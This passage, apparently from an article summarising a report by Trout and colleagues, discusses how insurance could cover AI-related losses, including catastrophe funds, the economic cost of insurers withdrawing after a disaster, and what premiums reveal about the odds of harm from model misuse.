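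Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so the report's optimistic forecast for ordinary coverage deserves some caution. It predicts that policies with limits in the billions will be achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. But even this report recommends that insurers exclude correlated losses they can't currently cover, such as failures at a company that supplies models. For biological attacks and other society-wide disasters, it suggests a fund shared by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government guarantees.

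The report also describes how insurers can make a disaster worse by withdrawing afterwards. The collapse of terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a similar withdrawal by insurers and an economic slowdown. An estimate of severity that included only direct damage would miss most of that loss.

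Insurance premiums could give a developer an independent estimate of the chance that harm exceeds a given threshold, from insurers who lose money if they charge too little. Suppose insurers charged $10 million a year for a policy that paid $1 billion if misuse of a model killed more than 50 people. Their estimate of the annual chance of such an event would presumably be below 1%, since the premium also covers their costs and capital. But they would pay the same $1 billion for 51 deaths as for 50 million, so the premium would not show how likely the larger death tolls are.
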